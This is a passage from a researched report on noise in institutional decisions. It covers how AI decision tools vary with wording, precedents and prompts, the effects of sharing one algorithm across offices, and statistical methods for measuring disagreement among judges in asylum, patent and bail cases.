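| GPT-4o-mini | 8.6% | 14.6% | 3.8% | 15.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 11.4% | 22.9% | 6.3% | 20.2% |
| Jev | 8.6–11.4% | 10.0–12.6% | 2.6–3.3% | 15.7–20.2% |

The two versions differed in only 3.8 per cent of pairs, but few complaints received money under any wording, and most pairs agreed because both versions got nothing. GPT-4o-mini showed about three-quarters less disagreement than the benchmark lottery would have produced, and GPT-5-mini about two-thirds less. The two GPT models judged different sets of rewrites, so the gap between their results may partly reflect the texts.

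Priest used Jev's probabilities to separate the causes. When Jev scored an identical text twice, an average of 2.1 percentage points of probability moved from one remedy to another. Reversing the order of the options moved 5.8 points. Two paraphrases in the same social style differed by 9.1 points, and two in different styles by 9.2. Changing the words shifted the probabilities, and it made almost no difference whether the new words suggested a richer or better-educated writer.

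On the 1,000 complaints, the styles of older, better-educated and higher-status writers received slightly more generous remedies, but no gap in payment rates exceeded half a percentage point. An auditor who looked only for discrimination would have found little, although about one complaint in seven had a mixed outcome under GPT-4o-mini.

Some of the differences in decisions may have arisen because the rewrites altered the facts. Two other models compared a sample of rewrites with the originals, and one flagged a material change in 3.3 per cent of them, the other in 11.7 per cent. After Priest removed the suspect rewrites, GPT-4o-mini still gave different decisions to 4.7 per cent of pairs, against 5.0 per cent before. Real changes in the facts, such as a documented bank error, changed the tools' outcomes at least 49 times as much as style did.

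Priest then tried rewriting all the complaints into one plain style before the decision. This cut GPT-4o-mini's education gap by 94 per cent and its social status gap by 87 per cent, but it did not measurably reduce disagreement between decisions on different versions of the same complaint. The rewritten complaint is a new paraphrase whose wording still depends on the original's. Taking a majority vote over three standard styles lowered GPT-4o-mini's disagreement from 4.1 to 3.6 per cent, a fall too small to distinguish from chance.

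### Past decisions, instructions and choice of model

Many tools retrieve similar past cases and give them to the model along with the policy. In *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions*, Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how much the recorded outcomes of those cases affect a new decision. In one example, a guest asks Airbnb for a refund because the hot water runs out after ten minutes. Without any past cases, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash approved the request in three of six runs. Yao and colleagues then added three similar past cases with weaker claims. The model approved the request in none of six runs when all three cases were recorded as refused, and in all six when they were recorded as approved with the facts unchanged.

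Yao and colleagues tested models on 65 refund, warranty and claim requests under nine paraphrased public policies. Switching the recorded outcomes of past decisions from refusal to approval raised the approval rate by 39.1 percentage points for DeepSeek, 28.2 for Claude Haiku 5.5, 23.3 for GPT-6 Luna and 11.0 for Claude Sonnet 5.5. They detected no such increase in the larger Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6.1 Sol. Telling DeepSeek that past decisions might be wrong reduced its increase to 21.8 points.

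An office may want its tool to follow precedent. DeepSeek agreed with human annotators more often when the recorded outcomes matched the annotators' view, and less often when they contradicted it. If an early mistake enters the archive, the tool may repeat it, and that decision could enter the archive too. Two branches with different archives could increasingly decide the same case differently, even with the same software and rules.

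Past cases still skewed the models' decisions even without their recorded outcomes. All six Claude and GPT models approved fewer requests when the past cases shown with them had strong claims than when they had weak ones. Having only ten minutes of hot water apparently seemed less serious next to a flat with no water at all.

These effects apply to close calls, because Yao and colleagues chose requests that DeepSeek had approved in one, two or three of four trial runs. That selection was noisy, since only 24 of the 65 requests still had approval rates between 25 and 75 per cent in 34 further runs. The recorded outcomes still had a large effect in both groups, at 35.1 points for those 24 requests and 41.5 for the others.

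Standing instructions can change a tool's decisions even more. In *The Patent Lottery* (2026), Jang, Zidny and colleagues simulated 14 patent examiners with one model, Qwen3-235B, and gave each of them 100 real cases that had gone to appeal. The prompts set each examiner's strictness, seniority and other traits as numbers. The most lenient profile allowed an application, outright or after amendment, 99.5 per cent of the time, and the strictest did so 7.0 per cent of the time.

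Most of this spread came from the prompts, which told strict examiners to resolve doubts by rejecting. Each simulated examiner decided each case only once, so the main experiment measures the effect of instructions rather than variation between runs. But raising the seniority number alone increased favourable decisions by 6.4 points, although Jang and colleagues never told the model whether senior examiners should be more generous. An office that lets each member of staff write standing instructions for the tool could therefore reintroduce level noise, sometimes unintentionally.

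An applicant's prospects depended on the model as well as the profile. When Jang and colleagues repeated the exercise on 50 of the cases, the lenient profile produced favourable decisions 62 per cent of the time with the small Qwen3-8B and 82 per cent with Qwen3-32B, compared with 99.5 per cent with the largest model on the full set. With Mistral Large, almost every decision outside the lenient profile was a request for amendment. The same profiles were the most lenient and the strictest under all six models.

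More runs cannot remove differences of this kind. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) compared five models' preferences between AI systems with those of human voters, over 23 pairs on which the voters had a clear favourite. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite settled on the human choice in 22 pairs after only 25 verdicts each. Luna, an OpenAI model, failed to settle on it in 16 pairs because its preference was either evenly split or opposite to the voters'. The larger Claude Opus failed in 8, so two models from the same vendor also gave different results.

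### Rankings of people who need help

Some agencies have to decide whom to help first. Homeless services in St Louis, for example, use questionnaires to judge how vulnerable each household is. In *Street-Level AI*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2025) gave real questionnaires from 325 single adults, 698 families and 561 young people to two small models, Llama-3-8B and a DeepSeek model of similar size. Because the data were confidential, the researchers used only models they could run on their own computers. For about 40 per cent of the possible pairs of households, the model chose which one needed intensive help more, and a standard algorithm turned these choices into a ranking.

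Pokharel and colleagues ran the whole procedure twice with each model and compared the two rankings by rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. For Llama, the correlation was 0.25 for single adults, 0.13 for families and 0.20 for young people. For DeepSeek, it was 0.48, 0.28 and 0.03, so a young person's place on DeepSeek's first list was almost no guide to their place on its second.

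The two runs may have used different samples of pairs, which would add some variation. That is unlikely to explain such low figures, because each single adult appeared in about 130 comparisons, enough for stable preferences to produce much the same order from either sample. The models do not seem to have judged vulnerability by any stable standard, and their choices had almost no relation to the official scores.

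In a second experiment with eight other models, most of them much larger, Pokharel and colleagues used only ten pairs of households and repeated each choice ten times. Here each model's choices were steady from run to run, but the models disagreed with one another. When given only predictions of which household was likely to become homeless again, GPT-3.5 almost always gave the more intensive help to the household at higher risk, while the other models, including GPT-4, favoured the household at lower risk. An agency that switched between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 would have reversed its priorities, and repeated runs of either model alone would not have revealed the difference.

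### Comparisons with human judges

In other experiments, language models were more consistent than people. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compared the sentences that 123 retired judges and GPT, Gemini and Claude models gave in two fictional cases, one of rape and one of violence. The models' sentences varied significantly less than the judges' and were closer to the judges' average sentence than the judges' own sentences were.

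*Comparing AI and Human judges* (2026), a pilot study, found that the sentences models gave in real cases were consistent between runs and between models, and about as severe as the courts'. According to NYU Shanghai's *Large Language Models as Jurors*, models asked to act as jurors in sexual assault cases varied less than human jurors but showed the same psychological biases.

These results are compatible with the unstable ones because the comparisons cover different sources of variance. Repeated runs of one model are like one judge reading a file many times, so they contain only occasion noise. A group of 123 judges adds level noise and pattern noise, which made up most of the disagreement in the 1974 and 1979 sentencing audits. The sentencing experiment with retired judges captured some differences between tools by using three model families and several ways of prompting. But the models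 all read the same description of each case, so the experiment left out the variation that arises when two clerks summarise one file differently or two archives supply different precedents.

Consistency across runs also depends on how clear the case is. Judges and models can both draw on established conventions for sentencing a rapist. Yao and colleagues, however, chose requests on which the model's answers varied, and the homelessness models had to rank hundreds of households whose circumstances were often similar. A tool may be very consistent on routine files but unreliable on the borderline files that lead staff to consult it.

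The finding that models lie closer to the judges' average than a typical judge does is weaker than it sounds. Suppose the judges average 8 years with a standard deviation of 3, and a model always answers 6. The model is 2 years from the average and a typical judge is about 3 years away, so the model is closer despite being consistently lenient. Any tool whose bias is smaller than the judges' scatter will pass this test. If the judges share an error, a tool that copies it will score better.

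A model can also be consistent because it ignores something that judges consider. Posner and Saran (2026), in *Judge AI*, gave GPT-4o the materials of a war crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. That experiment varied whether the defendant was sympathetic and which outcome the precedent supported. GPT-4o followed the precedent and ignored sympathy, as law students had done, while the judges were swayed by it. Sympathy was legally irrelevant here, so the model's decisions look less noisy, but ignoring a defendant's remorse would be an error in a case where the law gives it weight.

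*LLMs on Trial* (2025) tested models on judicial cases and found that those with more inconsistent answers tended to show less bias. One possible reason is that random variation blurs a systematic preference.

### One tool for everyone

Two models can be equally accurate and still disagree about individuals, which is called predictive multiplicity. If two models decide the same 100 applications and make 20 mistakes each, they agree on every application when the mistakes fall on the same people, but disagree on 40 when the mistakes fall on different people. Accuracy alone gives the institution no reason to prefer either model, so the outcome for those 40 people depends on an arbitrary choice between them. Priest cites research showing that retraining alone can change a model's predictions enough to make some individual decisions effectively arbitrary.

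If every office adopts the same model, the offices no longer disagree, but the 20 mistakes remain. In *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022), Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman are concerned about people whom the same algorithm shuts out of a whole range of opportunities for no good reason. They argue that an arbitrary decision by one organisation is not usually morally wrong in itself.

In a hypothetical example, 10,000 eligible people each apply to five housing associations, and each association wrongly refuses 20 per cent of them. If the associations' mistakes are independent, only about 3 people are refused everywhere, since 0.2⁵ is 0.00032. If all five use one tool that always gives the same answer, 2,000 people are refused everywhere. There are 10,000 wrongful refusals in both cases. Creel and Hellman propose adding some randomness so that fewer people are refused everywhere.

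Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan show in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) that sharing a tool can also make decisions worse overall. In their model, firms hire in turn from one pool, each taking the highest-ranked candidate still available, and every ranking contains errors. If the firms share a ranking, the second firm inherits the errors in the first firm's list instead of getting an independent assessment of the candidates. The firms' combined hires can therefore be worse even when the shared algorithm is more accurate than either firm's own judgment.

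One reply is that the hiring model fits few public institutions. Benefits agencies do not compete for the best claimants, and a claimant who is owed a payment should get it no matter who else applies. Repeated exclusion is still a concern when someone reapplies, appeals to an office that uses the same software, or deals with several agencies that bought the same product.

Another reply is that human decision-makers are less independent than the calculation assumes. Officials share training, guidance and prejudices, so more than 3 of the 10,000 people would probably be refused everywhere even without a tool. A shared mistake in the software is also easier to correct once someone finds it, because one change reaches every office, whereas fifty caseworkers may each need retraining. That advantage depends on somebody checking the tool against cases decided without it.

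Some also defend consistency on grounds of fairness. Deliberate randomness would treat equally deserving people differently, which is hard to justify for an entitlement but easier for a scarce resource such as a place in supported housing, where some deserving people must go without anyway. Kenny Peng and Nikhil Garg, in *Monoculture in Matching Markets*, describe a practical benefit of sharing an algorithm. In their model, a shared algorithm selects weaker applicants overall but places more of them with their first choice.

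Sharing a tool may also settle a professional dispute without anyone deciding to settle it. In *Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency* (2026), Wodziński, Wodzińska and colleagues gave seven models, 18 physicians and 17 psychologists descriptions of people with autism, ADHD or dyslexia and asked who needed long-term care or assistance. The models and the physicians granted support less often than the psychologists did. They tended to treat "basic life needs" as survival and self-care, while the psychologists also counted communication and social life. If disability boards all consulted one of these models, their decisions might become more uniform by moving towards the physicians' interpretation.

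The argument about shared tools depends on the tool giving the same answer to everyone with the same facts. Priest's results suggest that a language model may not do this. If offices all buy the same model, they could share its systematic errors while claimants' outcomes still vary with their wording.

### From the tool's answer to a person's decision

All these figures describe the tool's output, and a person who reads that output may follow it, ignore it or ask again. Their effect on final decisions depends on reliance. Suppose again that everyone moves a share *r* of the way towards the recommendation, but that the recommendations now vary as well, independently and with a standard deviation of *t*. If people's own judgments of the case have a standard deviation of *h*, the variance of the final decisions is:

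(1 − *r*)²*h*² + *r*²*t*²

If staff decisions have a standard deviation of *h* = 20 without the tool, and staff give its recommendation a weight of *r* = 0.5, a tool that always gives the same answer lowers the standard deviation to 10. If the tool's recommendations have a standard deviation of 10, the final figure is about 11.2, a reduction of 8.8 points instead of 10. If they have a standard deviation of 40, the final figure is about 22.4, so staff would have agreed more without the tool. At this level of reliance, the tool adds noise once its standard deviation exceeds about 1.7 times that of the staff. If staff copy the tool outright, it adds noise whenever it is less consistent than they are.

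Real caseworkers are unlikely to rely on the tool so uniformly. A caseworker might run it again until it supports the decision she already favoured, using the variation between runs to justify her own severity or leniency. A flip may also do no harm if the caseworker would have refused the claim whatever the tool recommended. The experiments by Priest, Yao, Jang, Pokharel and their colleagues included no caseworkers, and measuring how staff respond requires real cases in which some staff have the tool and others do not.

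## Random case assignment without AI

The decisions in an institution's own files affect real people, so studying them avoids the main weakness of a noise audit. But usually only one person decides each case, so nobody learns how a colleague would have decided it. Assigning cases by rota, by lot or by who is free partly solves this problem, because it gives decision-makers comparable caseloads. Comparing their decisions shows how lenient each person is, but much less about how often two people would disagree over the same case. An office that tries to detect the effect of an AI tool from its approval rates faces the same limitation.

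Such comparisons predate the statistics now used to make them. In 1932, criminologists in New Jersey documented wide differences between trial judges' sentences, according to a guide to the method by Emily Leslie and fellow economists.

### Why random assignment makes decision-makers comparable

Suppose a court receives 2,000 claims a year and a clerk randomly assigns 200 to each of ten judges. Every judge then gets roughly the same mix of strong claims, weak claims and badly prepared files. The mix is also similar on features that nobody records, such as how frightened a claimant seems. If Judge A approves 60 per cent and Judge B approves 30 per cent, their claims differ in merit only by chance. With 200 claims each, chance typically accounts for a gap of about 5 points, so nearly all of the 30-point gap comes from the judges.

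Few institutions assign cases by lottery, but many do something close to it. *Judicial Errors* (Norris, 2017) describes how the Federal Court of Canada handles appeals from people refused refugee status. Judges take turns on duty, and the judge on duty receives all the files that have piled up, usually on a Monday. Nobody reviews the files beforehand, and the court does not publish the rota, so a lawyer cannot easily time an appeal to reach a lenient judge.

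The US patent office first sorts applications by technology and sends each to a group of specialist examiners called an art unit. *Leniency Designs* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Hull and Kolesár, 2025), a manual for researchers who use such data, treats assignment as random only among examiners working in the same art unit at the same time. A chemistry examiner who grants more patents than a software examiner may see better applications.

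The same caution applies to courts. If half the asylum claims in one city are strong and only a fifth are strong in another, two judges with identical standards, one in each city, will approve 50 and 20 per cent of claims. A judge who was on leave until June may look lenient because a war that broke out in May made later claims stronger. In *Measuring Public Institutions and their Agents*, Auerbach and Sobel (2026) argue that some well-known figures on US asylum judges are not adjusted for such differences, and they compare each judge only with colleagues who could have received the same cases.

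### Checking the assignment

If cases are assigned without regard to their merits, the characteristics they had before assignment should be spread evenly across decision-makers within each court and period. Researchers check this by testing whether the judge's identity or leniency predicts the claimant's sex, nationality or other recorded characteristics. Norris found that lenient and strict judges received claimants with a similar mix of sexes and regions of origin and similar predicted chances of approval. A more sensitive test, which checked whether any judge's caseload differed from the others', found some imbalance in slightly more than half of his comparisons. This was acceptable for his analysis because the imbalances were unrelated to leniency.

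Fischman ran a similar check on asylum claims in New York and found that claimants' nationalities varied across judges slightly more than a random draw would usually produce (p = 0.06). He suspected this was because some judges had been active for only part of the year, while the mix of nationalities changed from month to month, so he studied only one nationality. He also dropped claims raised during deportation proceedings, because most of those claimants were in detention and the court might not have assigned their cases at random.

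A balance test can check only the case characteristics that are recorded. If a clerk sends the most distressing files to the most patient judge, the assignments could still pass the test, so researchers also need to know how the office actually assigns cases.

Dropouts after random assignment can also bias comparisons between judges. In Fischman's data, claimants were more likely to withdraw or abandon their claims when they were assigned a judge who seldom granted asylum. Suppose a strict judge receives 100 claims, 30 claimants give up, and the judge grants 14 of the other 70. The approval rate is 20 per cent of completed cases but only 14 per cent of all cases assigned to that judge. Fischman therefore counted withdrawn and abandoned claims as refusals.

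### Removing the effect of chance

Even judges with identical standards will have different approval rates, because some draw more strong cases than others. If each judge decides *n* cases and the true approval rate is *p*, chance alone gives the observed rates a standard deviation of

√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

If each judge decides 100 cases and the overall rate is 40 per cent, chance alone produces a standard deviation of √(0.24/100), or 4.9 percentage points, in the judges' rates. Suppose the observed rates have a standard deviation of 8 points. Variances add, so the variance due to the judges is 8² − 4.9², or 40, and the true standard deviation is about 6.3 points. If each judge had decided only 25 cases, chance alone would have produced a standard deviation of 9.8 points, and an observed 8 would be no evidence that the judges differed.

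A second method gives the same figure without the formula. The researcher randomly splits each judge's cases into two halves and calculates an approval rate for each. Luck in one half is unrelated to luck in the other, so whatever the two sets of rates have in common must come from the judges. In the example above, the covariance would be about 40, which matches the true variance found earlier, and the correlation would be about 0.45.

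Chance also distorts estimates for individual judges. In the same court, a judge who approves 56 per cent of 100 cases is 16 points above the average. Only 40/64 of the variance in the observed rates reflects real differences between judges, so the best estimate of this judge's true rate is about 50 per cent. If the court trains the six most lenient judges and measures them again a year later, their rates will probably have fallen towards the average even if the training had no effect.

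The leave-out estimators that Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues recommend help with a related problem, estimating how a decision affects its recipient, for example whether a patent makes a startup more inventive. Researchers compare firms that drew a lenient examiner with firms that drew a strict one, rather than comparing successful applicants with unsuccessful ones, because strong firms win more patents and would have invented more anyway. This method requires a leniency figure for the examiner of every application.

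Suppose an examiner granted 6 of 10 applications while the art unit as a whole granted 20 of 40. The examiner appears 10 percentage points more lenient than the unit. But for a firm whose application was one of the six, part of that gap comes from its own grant. Without that application, the examiner granted 5 of 9 and the unit 19 of 39, a difference of only about 7 points. If researchers include each firm's own application, strong firms' grants make their examiners look more lenient, and lenient examiners may seem to produce inventive firms even when patents have no effect.

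An older correction leaves the firm's application out of the examiner's rate but still counts it in the unit's average, which tends to push the error the other way. The unbiased jackknife instrumental variables estimator (UJIVE), which Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues favour, leaves it out of both. The F statistic measures how much examiners' rates differ relative to the differences that chance would produce, and it is about 1 when chance explains everything. By their rule of thumb, the error without any correction is roughly 1/F of the error in a plain comparison of successful and unsuccessful firms, or about a tenth when F is 10. When they reanalysed an earlier study of startups in this way, patents still increased firms' later applications and citations, but the size and precision of the estimates changed.

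### What approval rates reveal about disagreement

After all these corrections, a researcher knows each judge's true approval rate but not how often the judges would disagree. Fischman's example is two judges who consider the same cases and each rule for the plaintiff in half of them. They may choose the same half and never disagree, choose opposite halves and always disagree, or both flip coins and disagree about half the time. The gap between their rates is zero in all three situations.

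Approval rates do set limits, which Fischman works out as follows. Call the two judges' approval rates *a* and *b*, and let *x* be the share of cases that both would approve. Judge A alone approves *a* − *x* of the cases and Judge B alone approves *b* − *x*, so

disagreement = *a* + *b* − 2*x*

Nobody observes *x*, but it cannot exceed the smaller of the two approval rates, so disagreement is at least the gap between *a* and *b*. It also cannot be less than zero or less than *a* + *b* − 1, because two judges whose approval rates add up to more than 1 must both approve some of the same cases. Disagreement is therefore at most the smaller of *a* + *b* and 2 − (*a* + *b*).

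Fischman applies this to judges who approve 20 and 35 per cent. The table adds the case in which their decisions are unrelated:

| Overlap between the two judges | Both approve | Only one approves | Both refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| As large as possible | 20% | 15% | 65% |
| What unrelated decisions would produce | 7% | 41% | 52% |
| None | 0% | 55% | 45% |

The judges therefore disagree in at least 15 and at most 55 per cent of cases, and more data on their approval rates would not narrow that range.

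Fischman compared how often two US Supreme Court justices, who vote on the same cases, actually disagreed with the range their voting rates allow. In the terms from 2000 to 2009, Clarence Thomas voted in the liberal direction 29 per cent of the time and Ruth Bader Ginsburg 62 per cent. With those rates, they could have disagreed in anywhere from 33 to 91 per cent of cases. They disagreed in 41 per cent. Ginsburg took the liberal side against Thomas in 37 per cent, and Thomas took it against Ginsburg in 4 per cent. The actual rate was close to the lower bound, but treating the gap between their voting rates as their rate of disagreement would have missed a fifth of it.

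With more than two judges, the lower bound is the average gap in approval rates over all pairs. The upper bound needs more care, because if two judges disagree on every case, a third must agree with one of them each time. Fischman imagines a court of seven judges with approval rates of 10, 20, 25, 30, 35, 50 and 60 per cent. The average gap is 21 points, which is the lower bound. Disagreement is greatest when approvals are spread as evenly as possible over the cases, so that 70 per cent of cases get two approvals and the rest get three. Of the 21 pairs of judges, 10 disagree on each case with two approvals and 12 on each case with three, so the upper bound is 50.5 per cent.

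These ranges make reforms hard to evaluate, because the range before a reform usually overlaps the range after it. If two judges approve 20 and 50 per cent of cases, and the lenient one approves everything that the strict one does, they disagree in 30 per cent of cases. If new guidance moves both to 35 per cent, but each chooses claimants as if independently at random, they disagree in about 46 per cent. An official who looked only at approval rates would see the disparity disappear and miss the rise in disagreement.

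Fischman suggests two ways to narrow the range. One is to split the cases by type. Two judges may each approve half of all claims because one approves 80 per cent of claims from country X and 20 per cent from country Y, while the other does the reverse. Their overall rates allow perfect agreement, but the judges must disagree on at least 60 per cent of claims from each country. Splitting may leave the range unchanged but never widens it. The other is to find cases that several judges decided, either in a noise audit or in courts where judges sit together.

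### How much error the gaps imply

The same arithmetic limits how often judges can be right, even though nobody knows which decisions are correct. Suppose the law gives one right answer in every case and requires approval in 30 per cent of them. A judge who approves 60 per cent must then be wrong in at least 30 per cent of cases, and a judge who approves 10 per cent must be wrong in at least 20 per cent. The minimum error rate for the whole court is lowest when the correct approval rate equals the median judge's rate. For the seven judges above, the median is 30 per cent and the average distance from it is 12.9 points, so they must get at least 12.9 per cent of cases wrong, whatever the correct approval rate is.

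The more cases a reader considers indeterminate, meaning that the law allows either outcome, the less error the judges' disagreement implies. If no judge in this court is ever wrong, at least half the cases must be indeterminate, because the judges at 10 and 60 per cent differ in at least that many. Fischman plots the lowest possible error rate for each share of indeterminate cases. He doesn't say where on this curve the truth lies, because that depends on one's theory of law. The curve gives only a minimum, so a court whose judges all make the same mistake could be wrong far more often.

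### Whether strict judges are strict in every case

Disagreement between two judges equals the lower bound when the judge with the higher approval rate would approve every case the other would approve. Fischman calls such a pair monotonic. If every pair of judges in a court were monotonic, we could calculate exactly how often they disagreed from their approval rates alone, and all the noise would be level noise.

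The assumption is probably false. It requires judges to rank every case in the same order and differ only in the threshold they apply. It fails if one judge is harsh on burglars and lenient on fraudsters while a colleague is the opposite. Fischman gives the example of employment discrimination, where the judges least likely to side with employees in typical cases may be the most sympathetic to claims of reverse discrimination. He expects the assumption to be closer to true for a narrow set of similar cases than for a court's whole docket. In sentencing, the noise audits of 1974 and 1979 had already found that much of the disagreement between judges came from how they reacted to particular kinds of case.

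Judicial panels allow a direct test because several judges decide the same case. *Monotonicity among Judges* (Sigstad, 2026) examined about 2,900 cases from five-judge panels in two Brazilian courts and from the nine-member US Supreme Court. It counted cases in which a judge took the tougher side while a colleague with a stricter overall record took the lenient one. This happened in 35 per cent of divided cases at the São Paulo appeal court, 42 per cent at the US Supreme Court and 49 per cent at Brazil's Superior Court. These figures overstate how often any one pair of judges breaks the pattern, because a case counts if even one pair is reversed. In the US Supreme Court cases that counted, about three of the 36 possible pairs were reversed.

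The gap between two judges' overall rates can understate how often they disagree. In the 59 cases that Judges Castro and Coelho decided together in São Paulo, Coelho was the stricter in 14 per cent and Castro in 3 per cent. They therefore disagreed in 17 per cent of cases, although their overall rates differed by about 10 points. Panel decisions may also understate how often judges sitting alone would disagree, because panel members discuss the case and, as Fischman points out, often feel pressure to reach a consensus.

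Most studies have no panels, so researchers check monotonicity indirectly by testing whether judges who are strict on one type of crime are also strict on others. Sigstad ran this check on his own data, treating each vote as a separate case. The data passed, although the panel votes showed that violations were common. *Judging Judge Fixed Effects*, by Frandsen, Lefgren and Leslie, offers a broader test and applies it to pretrial detention in New York. The test covers both monotonicity and the assumption that judges affect defendants only through the decision under study, so a researcher cannot tell from a failure which of the two is false.

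Violations matter less to researchers who use leniency to estimate the effects of imprisonment or of a patent. These estimates need only a weaker condition, that the judges who would choose the tougher outcome in a case are on average stricter than those who would not. Sigstad found that this condition failed in 4 to 11 per cent of cases, and BI Norwegian Business School's *Are strict judges always strict?* (2026), his summary for general readers, describes the resulting bias as remarkably small. Violations matter more to someone measuring how often judges disagree, because every reversal is a disagreement that the approval rates hide. Panel data can still help. *Evaluating Counterfactual Policies Using Instruments* (2025) proposes using disagreement rates from panels, or from radiologists who read the same X-rays, to set plausible limits where only one person decides each case.

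### Asylum judges in the United States

Differences between judges are largest in asylum cases, where their meaning is also most disputed. *Refugee Roulette*, a law review article by Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, argued that the result of an asylum claim depends largely on which official decides it. *Asylum Outcome Increasingly Depends on Judge Assigned*, by TRAC, a research group that collects US government records, reported that the typical applicant's chance of being granted asylum could differ by more than 56 percentage points depending on the judge, for example from 15 per cent with one to 71 per cent with another.

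TRAC's figure is the range across a court's judges, which is much wider than the typical difference between two judges. In Fischman's hypothetical court, the range is 50 points, while the average gap between two judges is 21.

Fischman's own estimate uses 2,593 claims that Chinese applicants brought in the New York immigration court in 2003. Among judges with at least 50 of these claims, approval rates ranged fairly evenly from 2 to 89 per cent, so the gap was not due to a few outliers. He calculated that two randomly chosen judges would disagree on between 28.8 and 51.7 per cent of the claims. Allowing for chance reduces the lower bound to 26.6 per cent. In a draft of the article, Fischman warned that his method of allowing for chance needed correction but expected the results to change little. Sampling error is in any case small compared with the 23 points between his bounds.

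If each of these claims had a single right answer, the judges must have decided at least 20 per cent of them wrongly. If the law gave no single right answer to a fifth of the claims, at least 10 per cent of all the decisions were still wrong. The judges could have made no mistakes only if at least 84 per cent of the claims had no single right answer.

Auerbach and Sobel think the whole literature has exaggerated the problem. They object that earlier researchers inferred disagreement from differences in approval rates, which alone do not determine agreement, and did not properly allow for judges hearing different kinds of case. They studied applications filed across the country between May 2007 and September 2014, compared each judge with eligible colleagues, and found limited disparity and substantial potential agreement. To get narrower bounds than Fischman's, they added assumptions about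 what evidence each judge would see and how a colleague would respond to it, so their finding on agreement depends partly on how realistic those assumptions are.

Their first objection is strongest when judges have similar approval rates, because almost any amount of disagreement is then possible. It has little force when the rates are far apart. If judges with rates of 2 and 89 per cent draw from the same pool, they must disagree in 87 to 91 per cent of cases. The dispute therefore depends on whether such gaps survive a fair comparison. They did in Fischman's data, when he compared claims from one court, one year and one nationality. Both findings may be right about their own data, because his claims came from 2003, before the period that Auerbach and Sobel cover, and a single court can be far more divided than the national average.

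### Refugee appeals in Canada

Canadian refugee appeals gave Norris some evidence about the joint decisions Fischman could not observe. A judge first reads the papers and decides whether the claimant has an arguable case. If so, another judge usually holds a full hearing. The screening judge gives no reasons, and according to the judges Norris spoke to, the hearing judge seldom looks up who did the screening. The two decisions are therefore nearly independent opinions on the same claim.

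Researchers can use the hearing judge's decisions to separate leniency from consistency. Suppose two screening judges each let through 15 per cent of claimants, and hearing judges approve 48 per cent of the claimants chosen by the first and 38 per cent of those chosen by the second. The first judge is then better at recognising claims that colleagues will find strong. Norris found differences of about this size among judges who let through similar shares.

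To turn this into a rate of disagreement, Norris assumed that each claim has an underlying strength, which every judge perceives with some error, and that each judge approves claims that seem to pass a personal threshold. The threshold represents leniency, and the size of the error represents inconsistency. He estimated that two screening judges with almost the same approval rate would disagree on 13.2 per cent of claims. Because the judges approved so few claims, this means that an equally severe colleague would have refused 57.6 per cent of an average judge's approvals. His doctoral thesis, *Three Essays in Applied Microeconomics* (2018), places this about halfway between perfect consistency and flipping coins.

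Across all pairs of judges, including those with different thresholds, the disagreement rate was 23.1 per cent. If the judges had perceived every claim perfectly, their different thresholds would still have made them disagree on at least 8 per cent. Most of the noise therefore came from differences in which claimants the judges approved, which comparisons of approval rates do not detect.

The 13.2 per cent figure depends on the assumption that two judges' errors about the same claim are unrelated. If a badly translated document misled both judges in the same way, they would disagree less often. On the most favourable assumption, the figure falls to 3.6 per cent. Norris also had to assume particular shapes for the distributions of claim strength and error.

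It is harder to tell whether the errors are pattern noise or occasion noise. If judges had settled but different philosophies, some pairs should agree unusually often. Norris found no sign of this and concluded that most of the inconsistency came from judges misjudging the strength of claims. That is suggestive, but judges could also have fixed personal preferences that no colleague shares, which would not make any pair agree unusually often.

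Some of the inconsistency was avoidable. Judges became much more consistent during their first year and continued to improve for at least ten years. Heavy workloads made judges less consistent during their first five years but had no effect on more experienced ones. The 1974 sentencing audit found that judges with more than five years' service agreed with one another no more than newer ones did, but it may have missed the effect of experience because the largest gain in Canada came well before five years. Judges appointed after a 1988 reform, which let committees of legal experts reject unqualified candidates, were also more consistent. Norris calculated that if the less consistent half of the judges had matched the median judge, disagreement between pairs of equally severe judges would have fallen from 13.2 to 8 per cent.

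### Similar bail cases in Texas

When only one judge decides a case, researchers can compare decisions on similar cases. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this with about 22,000 bail decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas, between 2020 and 2025. The magistrates chose between releasing the defendant on a personal bond, which requires no payment up front, and setting a bail amount.

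The researchers took a case from one magistrate and found two others with similar charges, criminal records and ages, one decided by the same magistrate and one by a colleague. They repeated this about 1,000 times for each pair of magistrates. Decisions by the same magistrate matched 76 per cent of the time, and decisions by different magistrates about 55 per cent.

The difference of 21 points is more informative than either figure alone. Similar cases are not identical, so some of the 24 per cent mismatch within a magistrate's own decisions reflects differences between defendants, and the rest is occasion noise. If the matches are equally close in both comparisons, the additional mismatch between magistrates must come from level noise and pattern noise. But the matching relies on recorded features, so if some magistrates work shifts with more serious cases of the same type, part of the difference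 comes from the cases.

Manchanda and colleagues misleadingly describe 55 per cent agreement as close to random guessing. Magistrates granted a personal bond in only 17.5 per cent of cases, and two people who each granted that share at random would agree 71 per cent of the time, mostly by both refusing. Agreement can be lower if magistrates' rates differ widely. For example, a magistrate who grants 5 per cent and one who grants 50 per cent will agree about half the time if their decisions are otherwise unrelated. The 55 per cent figure therefore probably reflects a good deal of level noise, which the study does not separate from pattern noise.

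The rules that the magistrates seemed to follow provide better evidence of pattern noise. Manchanda and colleagues fitted a small decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions about the case, to each magistrate's decisions. For 17 of the 21 magistrates, the tree reproduced at least 85 per cent of the decisions it was fitted to. The trees differed between magistrates, and two magistrates' trees gave opposite answers for 94 per cent of defendants aged 24 or younger. This kind of disagreement is stable and partly predictable, so a court could discuss it and agree on a common approach to young defendants.

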